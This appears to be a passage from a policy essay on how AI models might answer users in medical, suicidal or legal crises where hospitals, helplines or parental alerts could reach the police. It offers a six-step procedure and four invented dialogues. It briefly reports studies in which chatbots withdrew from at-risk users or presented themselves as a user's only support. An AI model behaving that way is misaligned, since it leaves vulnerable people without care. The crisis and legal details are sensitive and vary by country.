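
1. Immediate danger to life. If someone may die soon, give the fastest route to medical care in the first sentence. Don't make it depend on an answer about location, age or law.
2. Medical need. If nobody is dying, find out whether the user needs treatment and how soon. Medicine to prevent HIV after a rape can't wait for a week of legal research.
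3. Location. Use the product's location data if they are reliable. Otherwise ask for the country, and for the state or region only where it changes the answer.
4. Likely reporting. Check who answers, what they must report and when they call the police. Include the company's own alerts to parents or contacts.
5. Options. Offer two or three, such as a helpline, a clinic and a trusted person, and explain in a sentence what each might pass on.
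6. The user's choice. Let the user choose. If they decline, ask what makes it difficult, and return to step 1 if the danger rises.

The assistant should not volunteer a legal warning during step 1, because a delay could be fatal. If the user asks whether the police will come, it should answer truthfully and briefly, then repeat the medical advice. A lie might get one person into an ambulance, but users who later learned of it would have good reason to ignore future referrals.

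Step 5 can still help where no outside service is safe. Partnership on AI describes safety planning, in which a clinician and patient write down warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to keep lethal means out of reach. An assistant could help with a basic version without sending the user's name to anyone. The plan would still be a record, so the user might prefer to keep it on paper. A safety plan can't replace treatment for an overdose.

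Step 6 requires the assistant to stay in the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk, contrary to clinical best practice. But the assistant shouldn't become the user's only support. In Nepal's tests, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also presented themselves as the user's support more often.

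### Four short dialogues

The four users below are invented, and clinicians and local lawyers should check any such wording before a company uses it.

A woman in Lahore writes that she took a packet of tablets an hour ago and is afraid the hospital will call the police. The assistant should reply: "Please go to the nearest hospital now, or ask someone to call an ambulance. Take the packet with you." Since she has raised the police, it can add: "The hospital may tell them. The law is in dispute, so I can't promise what the police would do, but you need treatment even if you feel well." While the Shariat Court's ruling is under appeal, the assistant shouldn't assure her that attempted suicide is legal in Pakistan. It also shouldn't send her across the city to a more discreet private hospital, or suggest that she hide what she took, because the doctors need to know the drug to treat her. If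 she were describing an attempt from last year, the assistant could check that she is safe tonight and then suggest a counsellor whose reporting policy the company has verified.

Suppose a woman in Texas writes that she is bleeding after taking abortion pills and doesn't want to see a doctor because of the state's ban. The assistant should ask how heavy the bleeding is and whether she feels faint or feverish. If she replies that she has soaked several pads in the past hour and is dizzy, it should tell her that this could be dangerous and that she should call 911 or get someone to take her to an emergency room now. If she asks about the police, it can explain that no law is known to require hospital staff to report a patient's own abortion, but that some staff have reported patients anyway. It shouldn't promise that she can't be prosecuted, since prosecutors have used other laws.

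She should tell the doctors anything that affects her treatment. The assistant has no medical reason to ask who gave her the pills, and the answer could incriminate a friend. If the bleeding were light, she would have time to call the M+A Hotline about her symptoms and the Repro Legal Helpline about what she has to disclose.

The 16-year-old in Kampala writes that her father has found out about her girlfriend and that she wants to die. The assistant should ask, "Have you taken anything or hurt yourself, and is anyone about to hurt you?" She says no, but her father will be home in an hour. She may need to be somewhere else before he arrives, so the assistant should ask whether there is an adult she trusts who wouldn't tell him. She mentions an aunt. The assistant could help her message the aunt, "Things are bad at home. Can I come to you tonight?" The message doesn't mention the girlfriend,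 so it reveals less if somebody else reads it.

The assistant should avoid suggesting family counselling, which might lead her to a group that campaigns against homosexuality. If it knows of a suitable helpline, it can tell her that she may talk about her fear and her suicidal thoughts there without naming her girlfriend or explaining the relationship. If her account is linked to her father's, the assistant should tell her, because an alert could reach him. A better product would hold that alert while a reviewer checks whether her father is the danger. If she had taken pills, she would need a hospital even if the staff might contact her parents.

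A man in Los Angeles writes that his friend has stopped breathing after injecting heroin. He is on probation and asks whether he will go to jail if he calls 911. The assistant should tell him to call 911 now, put the phone on speaker, give naloxone if he has it, and do what the dispatcher says. If he asks again about his probation, the assistant can reply that California law protects both of them from some drug charges but may not protect his probation, and that his friend could die within minutes. If someone else is in the room, that person can make the call while he helps his friend. He can ask a lawyer about his probation once the ambulance crew has taken over. If he were in Ohio, the state's overdose law wouldn't protect him at all, but the advice to call would be the same.

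### Uncertain location and minors

When an assistant doesn't know where a user is, it should still give medical advice but hold back legal assurances. It can say "you may need urgent treatment" anywhere, but "you won't get into trouble" may be false in Dhaka or Ohio. If two countries are likely, it can give both emergency numbers, labelled by country, and ask which applies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that referring a user to a helpline that has closed or never existed can deepen their distress, so the assistant should ask a short question rather than give an unlabelled guess. If someone is dying, it should skip the question and tell the user to call their local emergency number, which is the quickest accurate instruction.

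Some users won't reveal their location because they fear the police. The assistant can explain that it needs only the country, or let them pick it from a list without saying more about what happened. If a user still refuses, the assistant can give general medical advice and a link to an international directory, with a reminder to check whether a service contacts the police.

An assistant should check the reporting rules for minors separately because they often differ. In *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 21 people who had experienced sexual assault between the ages of 12 and 17 in one American state. The state's specialist nurses had to report every patient under 18 to child protection services, which passed the case to police and prosecutors. Mandatory reporting deterred 16 of the 21 from seeking formal help. Another two would have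 stayed away if they had known about it, and it made no difference to the other three.

The sample was small, some assaults had happened decades earlier, and the researchers found most participants through organisations that support survivors. But the pattern also appears outside the United States. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting laws, describes adolescents in India who avoid sexual health and counselling services because adults must report child sexual abuse.

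These laws also protect children who can't protect themselves. A 13-year-old whose stepfather is abusing her may need someone to act even if she stays silent, and may be relieved when they do. The assistant should explain the duty to report without arguing against disclosure. It could tell her: "A doctor or counsellor may have to report this to people who protect children. They may also contact your family, so tell them if someone at home is hurting you." This is also easier to reconcile with Adam's Law than not mentioning doctors, since it gives the child a reason to talk to one and tells her what to expect.

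If the user's age is uncertain, the assistant can say that the rules may be different for people under 18. It doesn't need an identity document to say this, and asking for one could drive a frightened teenager away.

### Objections and replies

A warning may deter someone from life-saving care. With the invented numbers above, a warning that cut the chance of calling the police-run number from 0.3 to 0.2 would mean a loss of 5.6 points when death is near. The two people in Shaw's study who would have stayed away had they known show that this danger is real. The procedure therefore puts medical advice first and leaves out the warning in an emergency unless the user asks. Some users will ask, get a truthful answer and not call. The assistant can keep urging them to get treatment and look for another way to reach it, but it can't remove the risk that they will go without care.

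Outside an emergency, failing to mention the reporting duty can also do harm, because a user who learns of it only when a constable arrives may never seek help again. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing replies that explain what a proposed connection to a service would involve. Such a test should measure how many people make contact and what happens to them afterwards, because a warning that reduces calls to a dangerous service may be protecting people.

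Models also get the law wrong. A model trained on Pakistani headlines from May 2026 might tell a survivor that attempted suicide is definitely a crime again. The safest legal information to give is usually a fact that staff can verify, such as "the police answer this number." The assistant should take such facts from the company's records, not from memory. If a record is out of date, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. It should leave predictions about whether a particular user will face charges to a lawyer.

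A harder objection is that an assistant shouldn't help people evade valid law. It shouldn't help anyone destroy evidence, invent a story for the police or hide an injured child. But telling users that a helpline is confidential, or that they can speak to a lawyer, helps them use options the law allows. Those options can include going to the authorities. For a first-time drug user in Singapore, surrendering to the narcotics bureau may be legally safer than seeing a doctor, and an honest assistant should mention it.

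Even so, steering users towards services that don't report means the police will learn of fewer offences. That is much easier to justify when the only person at risk is the one asking for help, as after a suicide attempt, than when a parent describes harming a baby and asks which clinic won't report it. In the parent's case, the assistant should direct them to urgent help for the child and shouldn't suggest how to avoid the report. Uganda's law is the most difficult case, because a court has upheld most of it. Refusing to help police find a gay teenager does make the law harder to enforce, but the assistant can protect her from violence and suicide without helping her break it.

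Each question in the procedure, including the one about location, creates a further record. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that the bridge conversation they propose may require collecting more information, and keeping it for longer, than a quick referral would. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, restricting who receives it, not training models on crisis conversations, and letting users control deletion. A company could go further by discarding the user's country after using it to select a service, instead of adding it to the user's profile.

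The most incriminating question is often a medical one. In Bangladesh and Pakistan, attempted suicide is an offence only if the person has acted, so answering yes to "Have you taken anything?" could support a charge. The assistant should still ask it when an overdose is possible, because the answer may save the user's life. That reason doesn't apply to asking a user who is safe tonight when and how they attempted suicide last year.
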